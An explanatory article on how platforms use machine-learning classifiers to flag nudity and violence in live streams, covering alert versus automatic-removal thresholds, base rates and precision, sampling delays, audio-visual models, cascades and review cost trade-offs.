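# AI flagging of live-streamed video: alerts, automatic removal and human review

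## What is an alert on a live stream, and how does it differ from a removal?

AI flagging of live-streamed video is the use of machine-learning software to search broadcasts for nudity, violence, self-harm and other breaches of a platform's rules while the broadcasts are still running. A live stream reaches viewers as the camera records it, with a delay of a few seconds at most. A platform can set the software to respond to a suspect stream with an alert, which notifies a person to check the stream and leaves it running, or with a removal, which ends the stream. Much of the debate about these systems is over which response a platform should choose for each kind of violation.

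Facebook gave an early public account of the alert design in late 2016, some months after it had opened its streaming service, Facebook Live, to all users. In *Facebook developing artificial intelligence to flag offensive live videos* (2016), a Reuters story that The Star published on 2 December, Joaquin Candela, the company's director of applied machine learning, said that flagging live video was still at the research stage and faced two challenges. The computer-vision algorithm had to be fast, and the system had to put streams in the right order so that "a human looks at it, an expert who understands our policies", and takes the video down.

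In that account, the software finds and ranks streams, and a person does any removing. Speed matters because an alert that arrives after the broadcast ends is too late to protect the people who were watching. Ranking matters because reviewers, whom a platform employs or contracts to judge content against its rules, can open only so many streams in an hour.

Facebook handled complaints from users in the same way. Its head of policy, Monika Bickert, said in MPR News' *In wake of shootings, Facebook struggles to define hate speech* (2016) that an algorithm never automated the decision. A large number of complaints had no automatic effect either, according to Pixel Envy's *Facebook Explains Censorship Policy for Live Video*, a blog post about the company's interview with TechCrunch. So by Facebook's account, shutting down someone's broadcast in 2016 required a reviewer.

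### What sets a stream apart from an upload

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes what usually happens to an online post. A user uploads a file. Software compares it with databases of known violating material and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise the platform publishes it, typically within seconds. If a classifier or another user later flags it as suspect, a moderator reviews it and may remove it, and the person who posted it can appeal.

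A live stream departs from this path at the first step, because no finished file exists when the first viewers tune in. The matching step mostly fails too, because it depends on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files already confirmed as violating. In *Real Time Threats*, a study of child-safety measures on streaming platforms based on company documents and 15 interviews, Gorwa and Thakur (2024) point out that video made on the spot has no earlier copy to match. Matching can still catch old footage played into a new stream, since a platform can sample frames and check those, but some interviewees doubted that this was worth the computing power because they thought such rebroadcasts were rare. For other live video, platforms have to predict violations from the picture and sound, which Gorwa and Thakur consider less reliable than matching, even for still images.

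Live video also differs from an uploaded recording because the harm may not have happened yet, and an ambulance may still be able to reach the person streaming. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a statement Facebook published in March 2019 after the Christchurch attack, Rosen explained that the company moves reports about videos that are still live to the front of the queue because this gives it a better chance of getting first responders to the scene.

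Television stations sometimes deal with the risk by delaying the broadcast. Rosen argued against doing this on Facebook Live because, with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay would not help, and because it would also hold back viewers' reports and therefore the call for help. The first reason is hard to dispute if people have to watch the broadcasts. The second holds only while the platform depends on viewers to raise the alarm, since software could scan the feed before the delay.

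Finally, a stream may leave no recording to remove. Hypertext's *Twitch transparency report shows significant growth but continued challenges* (2021) quotes Twitch, a streaming service that developed around video games, as saying that most of what its users stream is not recorded. GameDaily.biz's *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement* reports that, for this reason, Twitch acts against accounts and does not treat "content removal" as its main means of enforcement. For live video, "removal" can mean ending a running stream, taking down the recording afterwards, or taking down copies that other people have made, and only the first of these is specific to live video.

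### The vocabulary, on one stream

Suppose a swimming teacher streams a lesson for adults from a public pool, on a platform that forbids nudity. The platform runs the video through a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a piece of video, audio or text is to break a given rule. Gorwa and Thakur describe a commercial product of this type that takes consecutive frames from a live video, classifies them and returns scores for several kinds of harm. In their account, the client platform decides what to do about each score.

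Suppose the lesson scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it shows so many bare shoulders. A platform takes a set step when a score exceeds a threshold, and it can have several thresholds. If this platform sends an alert above 0.80 and ends a stream above 0.98, the lesson produces an alert but keeps running. The alert joins the review queue, a ranked list of alerts and user reports waiting for a reviewer. A reviewer opens it, sees swimsuits and closes it, without the pupils at home noticing.

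If the platform had set the threshold for ending streams at 0.80, the same score from the same model would have cut off the lesson. Ending a stream while it is running is an interruption, and this one would have been automatic because no person approved it first. So an alert and an automatic interruption can differ only in what the platform has chosen to do at a given score. Facebook (2021) described an arrangement of this sort for hate speech, with a high threshold for automatic removal and technology that also flagged content for further review. It said that a lower threshold would lead to more mistakes, which would harm people who were describing or condemning hate speech.

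Four more terms describe how well such a system performs. Suppose the platform carries 1,000 streams that evening, and ten of them break the nudity rule. The classifier flags twenty streams. Eight of these break the rule, and the other twelve, including the swimming lesson, are harmless.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all streams that break the rule | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
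| Precision | Share of flagged streams that really break the rule | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking streams that the classifier flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless streams that the classifier flags | 12 of 990, or about 1.2% |

The twelve false alerts make up 60% of all alerts but affect only about 1% of the harmless streams, so a vendor citing the second figure and a reviewer citing the first could describe the same system very differently and both be accurate. Lowering the threshold would catch at least as many of the ten violations, but would usually flag more harmless streams too.

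Companies tend to publish only some of these figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta measured these figures itself, across all kinds of content rather than live video in particular, and precision does not measure how much violating material stayed up. A platform can accept much lower precision in alerts than in removals, because a reviewer can catch a mistaken alert before it affects the broadcaster.

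### Responses in order of force

Alerting and interrupting are two of several possible responses to a flagged stream. The table lists the main ones from weakest to strongest, with what each one does and its consequences when the classifier is wrong.

| Response | Effect on the stream | Can a person undo it? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None; the platform stores the score | Nothing to undo | Practically none |
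| Alert | None until a reviewer acts | Yes, by closing the alert | A reviewer's time |
| Warn the broadcaster | A message appears on the broadcaster's screen | Yes, by withdrawing it | Worry; some people will stop streaming |
| Limit the audience | Fewer people can find or open the stream | Yes, while it runs | Viewers who never arrived |
| Blur | Viewers see an obscured picture | Yes, while it runs | The minutes that viewers missed |
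| Interrupt | The stream ends | Only in part | The live audience and the moment itself |
| Suspend the account | The broadcaster loses access to the service or to streaming | Yes, on appeal | Access, and sometimes income, until the appeal succeeds |

Services can also take steps between an alert and a removal. Ofcom lists down-ranking, blurring and age limits among the measures services use on content that comes close to breaking a rule, or that a classifier has flagged but no moderator has yet seen. Services also issue warnings on live video, though the published figures concern a different kind of rule. IT-Online reported that TikTok took action on about 58 million live sessions in the first quarter of 2026 for breaches of its rules on earning money from streams. That total includes both warnings and loss of earnings.

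The important dividing line on the scale is between blurring a stream and interrupting it. If a reviewer spots a mistake when the stream has only been blurred or subjected to a milder action, they can restore it while people are still watching. After an interruption, the platform can restore a recording or clear the broadcaster's record, which is worth doing, but it can't bring back the live audience. TikTok restored more than 3.75 million live sessions in the last quarter of 2025, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025*.

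Interrupting a live stream can silence a witness, possibly one who is asking for help. Morris (2016), in *Violent Content Is Allowed on Facebook Live, in the Right Context*, described a policy statement that Facebook issued in July 2016, the week a woman streamed the aftermath of a police shooting. Facebook said that "context and degree are everything". It would allow a witness to a shooting to go live to raise awareness or find the shooter, but would remove the same footage if someone posted it to mock the victim.

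When a classifier correctly flags a harmful stream, an alert alone leaves the stream up until a moderator reviews it. Ofcom says that with this approach, a service may wrongly remove fewer harmless items, but more people may see the harmful ones. How long they stay up depends on the review team. Twitch says that it responded to 82.6% of user reports in under ten minutes in 2024. That is quick, but viewers could still watch an assault for several minutes before a moderator responded.

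### From user reports to ranked alerts

When Facebook Live started, alerts came mostly from viewers. In its July 2016 statement, Facebook promised a team on call at all hours and said that a single report was enough to trigger a review. It later acknowledged that the vast majority of its removals in 2016, across all content, were based on user reports. The weakness of relying on reports is that someone has to be watching, object to what they see, and report it before the broadcast ends.

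A run of violent broadcasts exposed the problem with relying on viewers to report live video. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists among others a man who killed two people near Paris in June 2016 and then went live to call for more attacks, and four people who streamed the beating of a man with special needs for about half an hour in January 2017. By March 2017 the Wall Street Journal had counted at least 50 acts of violence on Facebook Live, as Fortune (2017) reported. A killing in Cleveland that April is often listed with these cases, although the shooting itself was not streamed. *Community Standards and Reporting* (Osofsky), Facebook's account of the case, shows that the killer uploaded a video of the shooting and then went live for five minutes to confess. By that account, the first reports of the confession reached the company after the broadcast had ended.

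Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had already conceded in an open letter of February 2017 that some suicides, a number of them streamed, could perhaps have been prevented if someone had realised what was happening and reported it sooner (full text in Ingram, 2017, *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto*). He added that AI already generated about a third of all reports to the review team. That figure counted reports from across Facebook, whether or not reviewers confirmed a violation, so it does not show that software was finding a third of the dangerous streams.

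On 3 May 2017 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would hire 3,000 more reviewers over the following year, on top of the 4,500 it already had. Fortune's headline, *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017), assigned all of them to live video. But Ortutay (2017), in *Facebook ramps up its response to violent videos*, reported that the new staff would deal with videos and other posts of all kinds, including hate speech and child exploitation. She also noted that in most cases Facebook still looked at violent material only if users complained.

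Facebook did not claim that hiring would be enough. "We'll never be able to look at everything," Zuckerberg told investors (Fortune, 2017). On the same day's earnings call, according to the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), he said that AI could in time "do a better job" of flagging and prioritising what reviewers should see. This was Candela's design again, with more people to review what the AI flagged. It was in use by March 2019, when Rosen wrote that Facebook used AI to detect and prioritise videos likely to contain suicidal or harmful acts, and that the company had about 15,000 content reviewers.

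The alert-only design is no longer universal. Instagram announced in December 2023 that a new automated effort had increased its automated deletions of live videos with adult nudity and sexual activity fivefold, as Gorwa and Thakur note. TikTok also removes content automatically when a violation is most clear-cut, and gives nudity as its example. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" across its content, live or not, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Under this plan, people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions, and software takes on more of the rest.

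## How does software detect nudity and violence while a stream is running?

A score such as the swimming lesson's 0.83 describes only a sample of the stream. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 pictures, and analysing all of them for every broadcaster would be extremely expensive. So the software scores each sample it takes and combines the scores into a decision about the stream. The choices at each step affect how soon an alert arrives, how often it is right and how much the system costs.

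### From camera to alert

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, runs Interactive Video Service (IVS), which carries live streams for other companies' apps, and Rekognition, which analyses images. AWS's *Moderate your Amazon IVS live stream using Amazon Rekognition* explains how to connect the two, with a working example. A platform that followed it would handle the swimming lesson as follows.

While the teacher streams, IVS records the video and saves a still picture, called a thumbnail, every 60 seconds by default. Each new thumbnail starts a program called the rules engine, which stops if it checked the channel too recently. It can also skip a thumbnail that is nearly identical to the previous one, which saves money on channels where little changes. The remaining thumbnails go to Rekognition, which returns labels for what each picture may contain, such as nudity, violence or hate symbols,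 with a confidence score for each label. The rules engine discards labels in categories that the platform does not moderate and compares the remaining scores with the platform's thresholds.

When a score crosses a threshold, the rules engine sends a notification, and a warning appears on a web page where moderators can dismiss it or stop the stream. The platform can also add a rule that stops the stream automatically.

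Sharp's walk-through for AWS, *Creating Safer Online Communities with AI/ML Content Moderation*, builds a smaller version from two functions. One labels each thumbnail and sends the result to the moderator's screen. The other ends the stream when the moderator presses a "Stop Stream" button. Sharp notes that a developer could trigger the stop function automatically for certain labels or confidence levels. In another AWS pattern, a single function has permission both to notify the channel's administrators and to stop the channel.

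A similar service, described in Alibaba Cloud's *High-frequency content moderation*, saves the flagged image and notifies the customer's server, where the customer's own software handles the next step.

The AWS designs analyse only pictures, although AWS says developers can extend its system to audio and chat messages. Software can check sound separately by transcribing speech and running the text through a classifier, or by feeding the audio directly into a model.

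Large platforms combine several of these inputs. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, built for a large streaming platform. The system cuts each stream into 20-second clips and extracts frames, sound and a speech transcript from each one. It does not use chat, but the researchers suggest adding it in future work.

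### How long detection takes

If a violation begins at a random moment on an IVS channel with the default settings, the next thumbnail comes 30 seconds later on average and 60 seconds at worst. According to AWS, the rules engine takes about 2 seconds on average to process a picture and send the notification. The moderators' page fetches new warnings every 10 seconds, which adds 5 seconds on average. The warning therefore appears after about 37 seconds on average and 72 seconds at worst, ignoring any delay in delivering the video and saving the thumbnail.

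A platform can reduce false alarms by waiting for several hits, meaning several samples that cross the threshold, before it sends an alert. Each extra hit costs a full sampling interval. If T is the interval, k the number of hits required, p the processing time and r the time between page refreshes, then:

average delay = T/2 + (k − 1)T + p + r/2

The table applies this formula to four settings, with p at 2 seconds and r at 10 seconds.

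| Sampling interval | Hits required | Average delay | Longest delay | Pictures per stream per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 1 | 67 seconds | 132 seconds | 30 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 37 seconds | 72 seconds | 60 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 97 seconds | 132 seconds | 60 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 22 seconds | 32 seconds | 360 |

Software that samples a frame every ten seconds and acts after two are flagged is faster and raises fewer false alarms than software that samples one every minute and acts on a single flag. But the platform has to analyse six times as many frames.

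These figures understate the delay, because the formula assumes that every picture taken during the violation crosses the threshold. If the model catches only 80% of such pictures, and its misses are independent, two hits take an average of 2.5 samples instead of two. At one sample a minute, that adds 30 seconds. Some violations also end before the next sample. If the software takes one thumbnail a minute, a 15-second violation has a one-in-four chance of appearing in one.

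AWS recommends sampling every one to two minutes if a platform aims to stop violating channels within three minutes, so that moderators have time to check. With two-minute sampling, the longest delay in the table would leave a moderator 48 seconds to review the stream and decide. AWS also suggests sampling reputable streamers less often than new ones. This sensibly reduces the amount of sampling, but it slows the response on established channels, which may have the biggest audiences.

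With clips, most of the delay again comes from waiting for the clip to finish. Yew and colleagues report that their classifier takes 0.4 seconds on average to process a 20-second clip, and that a slower branch, which compares the clip with past violations, takes about 4 seconds. If a violation starts at a random point in a clip, the clip ends 10 seconds later on average, so the classifier could return a first score about 10.4 seconds after the violation starts, provided that enough of the violation falls within that clip.

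### Why nudity is easier to sample than violence

Periodic sampling is well suited to detecting nudity because a single frame often contains all the visual evidence a classifier needs to recognise an undressed body. Someone who is undressed in one frame is also likely to be undressed a few seconds later.

In an early study, *Adult content in Social Live Streaming Services*, Lykousas, Gómez and Patsakis (2018) used single frames to detect nudity in replays from two mobile streaming apps, Live.me and Loops Live, collected between January and November 2017. They took one frame every three seconds and scored it with OpenNSFW, an existing model for recognising pornographic images. They then gave each broadcaster the highest score from any of their frames. They flagged 7,135 broadcasters on Live.me, using a threshold of 0.82, and 92 on Loops Live, using a threshold of 0.93. They checked 150 of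 these broadcasters by hand and found nudity or semi-nudity in every case.

Live.me had banned only 43.5% of its flagged broadcasters, while Loops Live had banned 96.7%. Lykousas and colleagues concluded that moderation on Live.me was highly ineffective, even though its moderators answered user reports around the clock. They partly blamed the audience, because viewers who enjoyed the content had little reason to report it.

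The comparison has some weaknesses. Semi-nudity may not always have broken the rules. The researchers also chose the thresholds that best separated banned broadcasters from the rest, so judging the bans against those thresholds was partly circular. And because they analysed replays, the results don't show whether software could have found the content in time. Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain all of the roughly 4,000 broadcasters whom an off-the-shelf model flagged but Live.me had not banned.

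Keeping the highest score is riskier when the result is a live alert, because a single odd frame can trigger it. An hour of video sampled every three seconds produces 1,200 frames. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 10,000, and its errors were independent, about 11% of harmless hour-long streams would trigger an alert. The real share would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors tend to cluster, but a long stream would still have many chances to trigger a false alert.

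Averaging the scores over a longer period reduces the effect of odd frames. Yew and colleagues tested this with sliding windows of one to five minutes. With a five-minute window, recall rose from 66.7% to 70.0% at 80% precision but fell from 47.4% to 46.1% at 90% precision.

Averaging also slows detection. Suppose a stream's clips score 0.05 until a violation begins and 0.95 afterwards, and the threshold is 0.5. A one-minute window holds three 20-second clips, so the average crosses the threshold after two violating clips, or 40 seconds. A five-minute window holds fifteen clips, so crossing the threshold takes eight violating clips, or 160 seconds. The classifier built by Yew and colleagues mainly detects unauthorised broadcasts of sports, films and television, for which that delay hardly matters, but a five-minute window would be a poor choice for detecting an assault.

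Violence is harder to sample because a single frame often doesn't show enough to identify it. A frame of two people holding on to each other on the floor could come from a judo class, a rescue or an attack. The seconds before and after, or the sound, may make clear which it is. A model therefore needs several frames in order, close enough together to show movement, and preferably the audio.

Software can recognise some violent scenes from one picture, for example when a weapon is visible, though weapons also appear in films, games and sport. Thumbnails taken a minute apart cannot show a movement that lasts two seconds, so the Rekognition design can label violence only when a single picture contains enough evidence.

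### What sound adds

Many moderation systems use sound only as a transcript, which loses tone of voice, crying, background noise and anything else that speech recognition does not turn into text. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, a paper mainly by TikTok researchers, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems can miss violations that are audible but not expressed in words, and can also flag threatening words that the original sound and picture would show to be harmless.

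Their alternative is an audio-visual-language model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. An audio encoder turns sound into numerical representations, and a connecting layer converts these into a form that a language model can process together with text and sampled video frames. The researchers trained it first on about a million hours of audio with machine-made transcripts, then on about 200,000 hours of labelled audio from the company's videos and live streams, and finally on a mixture of sound, pictures, text and instructions. TikTok uses the system in more than 100 regions.

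Ye and colleagues built two test sets from three months of platform traffic in more than 100 languages to measure how much sound contributed. The set for the rules on sexual content had about 45,500 samples, 12% of them violations, and the set for the rules on violence had 117,403 samples, 8% of them violations. At least three people labelled each sample independently, and up to six labelled ambiguous ones.

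The researchers compared three versions of the system. The first used a transcript and contextual metadata. The second used the same metadata but replaced the transcript with the audio, and left the model's existing vision-language part unchanged. The third also used the audio, but adapted the whole model to the task.

They reported the results as PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, from strict to lenient. A model that ranked every violation above every harmless sample would score 1. Random ranking would score roughly the share of violations in the test set, which is 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

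| Version | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
| Real audio, vision-language part unchanged | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
| Real audio, whole model adapted | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

For sexual content, the improvement from 0.447 to 0.554 looks reliable because the two intervals do not overlap. For violence, the rise from 0.559 to 0.580 is small and the intervals mostly overlap, so it is weak evidence that audio helped detection. The improvement could still be real because all three versions scored the same samples, and Ye and colleagues note that a proper comparison needs intervals for the paired differences.

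This is somewhat surprising, because a violent scene can depend heavily on sound. Ye and colleagues suggest that the evidence for sexual violations is often in tone and non-verbal sounds, which transcripts leave out. Transcripts may also capture more of the evidence of violence, such as spoken threats, but the experiment did not test this.

Not all of the improvement can be credited to sound. Replacing the transcript with audio added 0.041 for sexual content and 0.003 for violence. Adapting the whole model added another 0.066 for sexual content and 0.018 for violence. Some of the gain could come from avoiding transcription errors or from a better fit to the platform's rules, and Ye and colleagues do not claim to have separated these causes.

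A PR-AUC of 0.554 is about 4.6 times the score of random ranking on that test set, and the violence score of 0.580 is about 7 times the random score. The model therefore ranks violations much better than chance, but far from perfectly. The scores are a poor guide to accuracy in use. They are not the percentage of decisions the model gets right, and they summarise performance across all possible thresholds, whereas a platform has to pick one or two. The test sets also mixed uploaded videos with live streams, and the tests did not measure how quickly the model detected anything. If violations are rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test sets, precision at the same recall and false-positive rate will be lower too.

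Better speech recognition did not guarantee better moderation either. Ye and colleagues compared two training mixtures with the same total budget, one weighted towards transcription and the other towards questions about audio and non-speech sounds. The model trained on the second mixture had a higher error rate on a multilingual transcription test (29.9% against 20.3%), but it was better at detecting sexual content (PR-AUC of 0.565 against 0.459) and violence (0.580 against 0.517).

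Performance probably also varies by language. On the same transcription test, the finished model had an error rate of 4.7% in Italian and 45.5% in Arabic. The comparison of training mixtures showed that transcription errors do not translate directly into moderation errors, but a gap this large is a good reason to check moderation accuracy separately for each language, which Ye and colleagues also recommend.

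Yew and colleagues found a clearer benefit from audio on live clips. Adding sound to a small model that had used only pictures raised its recall at 80% precision from 44.5% to 57.2%. This result may not hold for violence, because their model mainly looked for unauthorised broadcasts, where a song or a commentator's voice may be a strong clue.

### Saving the large model for suspicious video

Larger models usually detect nudity and violence better, but a platform with many thousands of simultaneous streams cannot easily run them on every stream. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that foundation models (large models trained for general use) could outperform the moderation systems platforms had deployed, but concluded that real-time moderation at platform scale still posed substantial computational and practical challenges.

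A cascade can reduce the computing needed by having a smaller model screen everything and pass only suspicious material to a larger one. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok put into use for uploaded short videos. The cascade's first stage, the router, compares each new video with a bank of "seed videos" that represent known risks. It passes on only new videos that are similar enough to at least one seed video, which kept 97.5% of the traffic from going to the larger model.

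The second stage, the ranker, uses a model that processes both images and text and is built around a language model of about 7 billion parameters. It receives the video's visual features and a question asking whether the video breaks a rule. The researchers trained it to answer with a single word, yes or no, and calculated a score from the probability of each answer. A platform can then set thresholds on that score as it would for an ordinary classifier.

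On 50,000 test videos, the ranker reached an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. In live experiments covering 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased the number of automatic moderation actions by 41% on average, ranging from 22% to 66% by kind. Precision across the system also rose by 19%, so the increase in actions is unlikely to come simply from more mistakes. The cascade used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on all videos.

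However, Wang and colleagues drew the 50,000 test videos from those that the router had already sent to the ranker, so the F1 score measures the ranker's performance on suspicious videos and leaves out any violations that the router discarded. They acknowledge this risk. Losses compound across the stages of a cascade, so if a router sends on 90% of violations and the ranker catches 80% of those, the system catches 72% of all violations.

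A harmless live stream can become harmful at any moment, so the router would have to check each stream repeatedly instead of once. Splitting 10,000 streams into 20-second clips would produce 30,000 clips a minute. If the router filtered out the same 97.5%, the larger model would still have to examine 750 clips a minute, quickly enough for an alert to be useful.

Another way to save money is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Only the small model then has to run on live video. When Yew and colleagues used distillation to train their small classifier, its recall at 80% precision rose from 57.2% to 66.7%, which closed most of the gap with the large model's 70.7%. Smaller models save money because each processor can handle more queries. In a separate comparison without distillation, one graphics processor handled 87 queries a second with a model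 of 75 million parameters and 14 with a model of 650 million.

A small specialised model can outperform a large general-purpose one. Yew and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, without training it for the task. It reached an average precision (a measure similar to PR-AUC) of 8.3%, compared with 75.8% for their distilled classifier. The results in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* were better, but the tasks differed. To recognise an unauthorised broadcast, a model needs to know which channels have the rights, which it cannot tell from the picture alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a current model, so its score is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

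*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance paper on uploaded video, makes a stronger case for specialised models on grounds of cost. Its model writes a description of each video, including any details that might break a rule. In a test set of violating videos, it captured 54.3% of such details, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.1%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, captured 36.1%, partly because its safety training led it to refuse some requests. Yang and colleagues put the cost of processing a million videos at about $180 with their own model and $3,444 with Gemini.

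### Matching against past violations

A classifier learns general patterns from labelled examples. Similarity matching compares new video with specific violations the platform has already confirmed. It can also find video that merely resembles an earlier case, unlike the hashes that platforms use to recognise copies of a file.

The software uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from clips so that clips with similar content have similar lists. Yew and colleagues calculate an embedding for every 20-second clip and search an index of past violations for the closest entries. In their tests, the top five results included at least one relevant match 90.5% of the time.

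Visual resemblance alone produces many false matches, because streams share backgrounds, on-screen layouts and presentation styles. A second model compares the frames and transcribed speech of each pair of clips. The system then checks whether several matches fit the same timeline. If minute 3 of a new stream matches minute 41 of an old one, and minute 4 matches minute 42, the new stream is probably replaying the old one. Combining matches over five clips raised the rate of correct detections from 0.35% to 0.44%, while the rate of false detections stayed at 0.04%.

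The timeline check helps detect replays but not new assaults, which have no earlier recording to line up with. Only the looser resemblance between clips can help detect those. Yew and colleagues say that matching adds about 22% to their classifier's coverage and can find new kinds of violation. They do not report separate results for violence or nudity, so it is unclear how much matching helps with either.

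The abstract gives the matching branch a recall of 76% at 80% precision, but the detailed results for the model that compares pairs of clips give 66.1%. The classifier's recall is consistent between the abstract and the detailed results, at about 67% for the same precision.

Yew and colleagues also ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a system. Upgrading the classifier from pictures alone to pictures, sound and speech reduced views of violating streams by 1.2%. Upgrading the matching branch reduced views of unwanted streams by 0.6%. In a longer test of the whole system, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and matching reduced them by a further 2 to 4%. These reductions are much smaller than one might expect from a recall of two-thirds, probably partly because people can watch a stream before the software catches it. The platform's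 other safeguards may also have already removed some unwanted streams.

A model can also be given past violations as examples. One part of the system described by Yang and colleagues searches about 100,000 past cases for the three most similar to a new video and adds them to the model's instructions. In simulated tests, this raised recall on violations the system had previously missed from 51.1% to 53.6%, but lowered overall precision from 85.4% to 78.3%.

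The system built by Yew and colleagues sets the threshold for automated action at 90% precision and sends detections at 70% to 85% precision to human moderators before enforcement. The classifier finds 47% of violating clips at 90% precision and 76% at 70% precision, but at the lower level three in ten of the clips it flags are harmless.

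## Why does an accurate classifier still raise so many false alarms?

A classifier's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common violations are in the streams it checks as well as on the model. When violations are rare, there are so many more harmless streams that even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. The same model can therefore be precise enough to end streams automatically for a common kind of violation, but only precise enough to send alerts for a rare one.

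### One million streams

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a platform carries one million live streams in a day and checks them with a classifier that has 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The classifier looks for a rare violation, found in 1 stream in 10,000, and a common one, found in 1 in 100. For simplicity, its recall and false-positive rate are the same for both.

For the rare violation, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 violating streams. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. For the common violation, it catches 9,000 of 10,000 and wrongly flags 4,950. The platform could choose a stricter threshold, which would lower recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%.

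| Violation | Threshold | True flags | False flags | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Lenient | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Rare | Strict | 60 | About 100 | 37.5% | 40 |
| Common | Lenient | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5% | 1,000 |
| Common | Strict | 6,000 | 99 | 98.4% | 4,000 |

A short formula gives the number of true flags for each false one, where b is the base rate:

true flags per false flag = b/(1 − b) × recall/(false-positive rate)

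Only the last fraction depends on the model, and it is 180 at the lenient threshold and 6,000 at the strict one. Reaching 90% precision on the rare violation without losing recall would require cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of 500, to 0.001%.

At the strict threshold, automatic interruption would cut off 99 harmless streams to stop 6,000 common violations, which many platforms would accept. For the rare violation, it would cut off about 100 harmless streams to stop 60. If the system sent alerts for the rare violation instead, reviewers would need to do 160 short reviews.

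Real classifiers widen this gap because they detect some violations better than others. They tend to do better when most of the evidence is in the picture, as with nudity, so violations that are both common and easy to see are the best candidates for automation. A rare violation can still be a good candidate if the software identifies it almost without error, for example by matching a replay to known footage.

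The strict threshold lowers recall. If the platform acted only above it, 30 more of the rare violations and 3,000 more of the common ones would go unreviewed. The platform could send alerts for everything between the two thresholds, but for the rare violation these would include 30 true flags and about 4,900 false ones. At a minute per review, reviewers would work for 82 hours to find 30 violations, or 2.7 hours for each. For the common violation, they would find one every 2.6 minutes.

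Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then raised the confidence threshold for removing content and switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. These figures cover posts of all kinds, not just live video.

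Meta's removals for hateful conduct also fell, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today observed of a later Meta report. It is unclear how much harmful material stayed up as a result, because removal counts don't measure recall and Meta had also shifted its automated scanning towards serious violations such as terrorism.

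### Repeated checks on one stream

The false-positive rates in the example apply to whole streams. Error rates for single pictures add up over a stream, as in the earlier example of 1,200 frames. Software that samples a picture every ten seconds makes 360 checks in an hour. With a 0.01% chance of error at each check, and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^360 ≈ 3.5%

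Across a million harmless hour-long streams, that comes to about 35,000 false alarms, where a 0.01% rate per stream would give 100.

In real video, errors cluster on certain streams, such as a swimming lesson with bare shoulders in almost every frame. This clustering keeps the share of streams with a false alarm below 3.5%. The share would be 0.01% if every frame in a stream looked the same to the classifier.

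Requiring several hits before sending an alert filters out isolated errors. If errors were independent, only about 1 harmless hour in 280,000 would contain two false hits in a row. But if each false hit had a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 1.8% of streams would have at least one false hit and 0.9% would have two in a row. Requiring a second hit would then only halve the number of false alarms.

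Spacing the hits further apart filters out more errors but delays the alert. Requiring more hits will not prevent a false alarm on the swimming lesson, because the cause of the error stays in view for the whole hour.

### When to review and when to cut

A platform can set its two thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each response. Let p be the probability that a stream breaks the rule, given its score. Let W be the harm from cutting off a harmless stream and r the cost of a review. A violating stream does harm h if it runs until a reviewer ends it, and harm H if the platform does nothing. W, r, h and H must all be in the same unit.

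| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | pH |
| Send an alert for review | r + ph |
| Cut at once | (1 − p)W |

Review is cheaper than doing nothing when r + ph < pH, which rearranges to:

p > r/(H − h)

Cutting at once is cheaper than review when (1 − p)W < r + ph, or:

p > (W − r)/(W + h)

The platform should send an alert when p is between these two values. If review is so slow or expensive that the first value is higher than the second, no value of p warrants an alert, and the platform should cut the stream whenever p exceeds W/(W + H).

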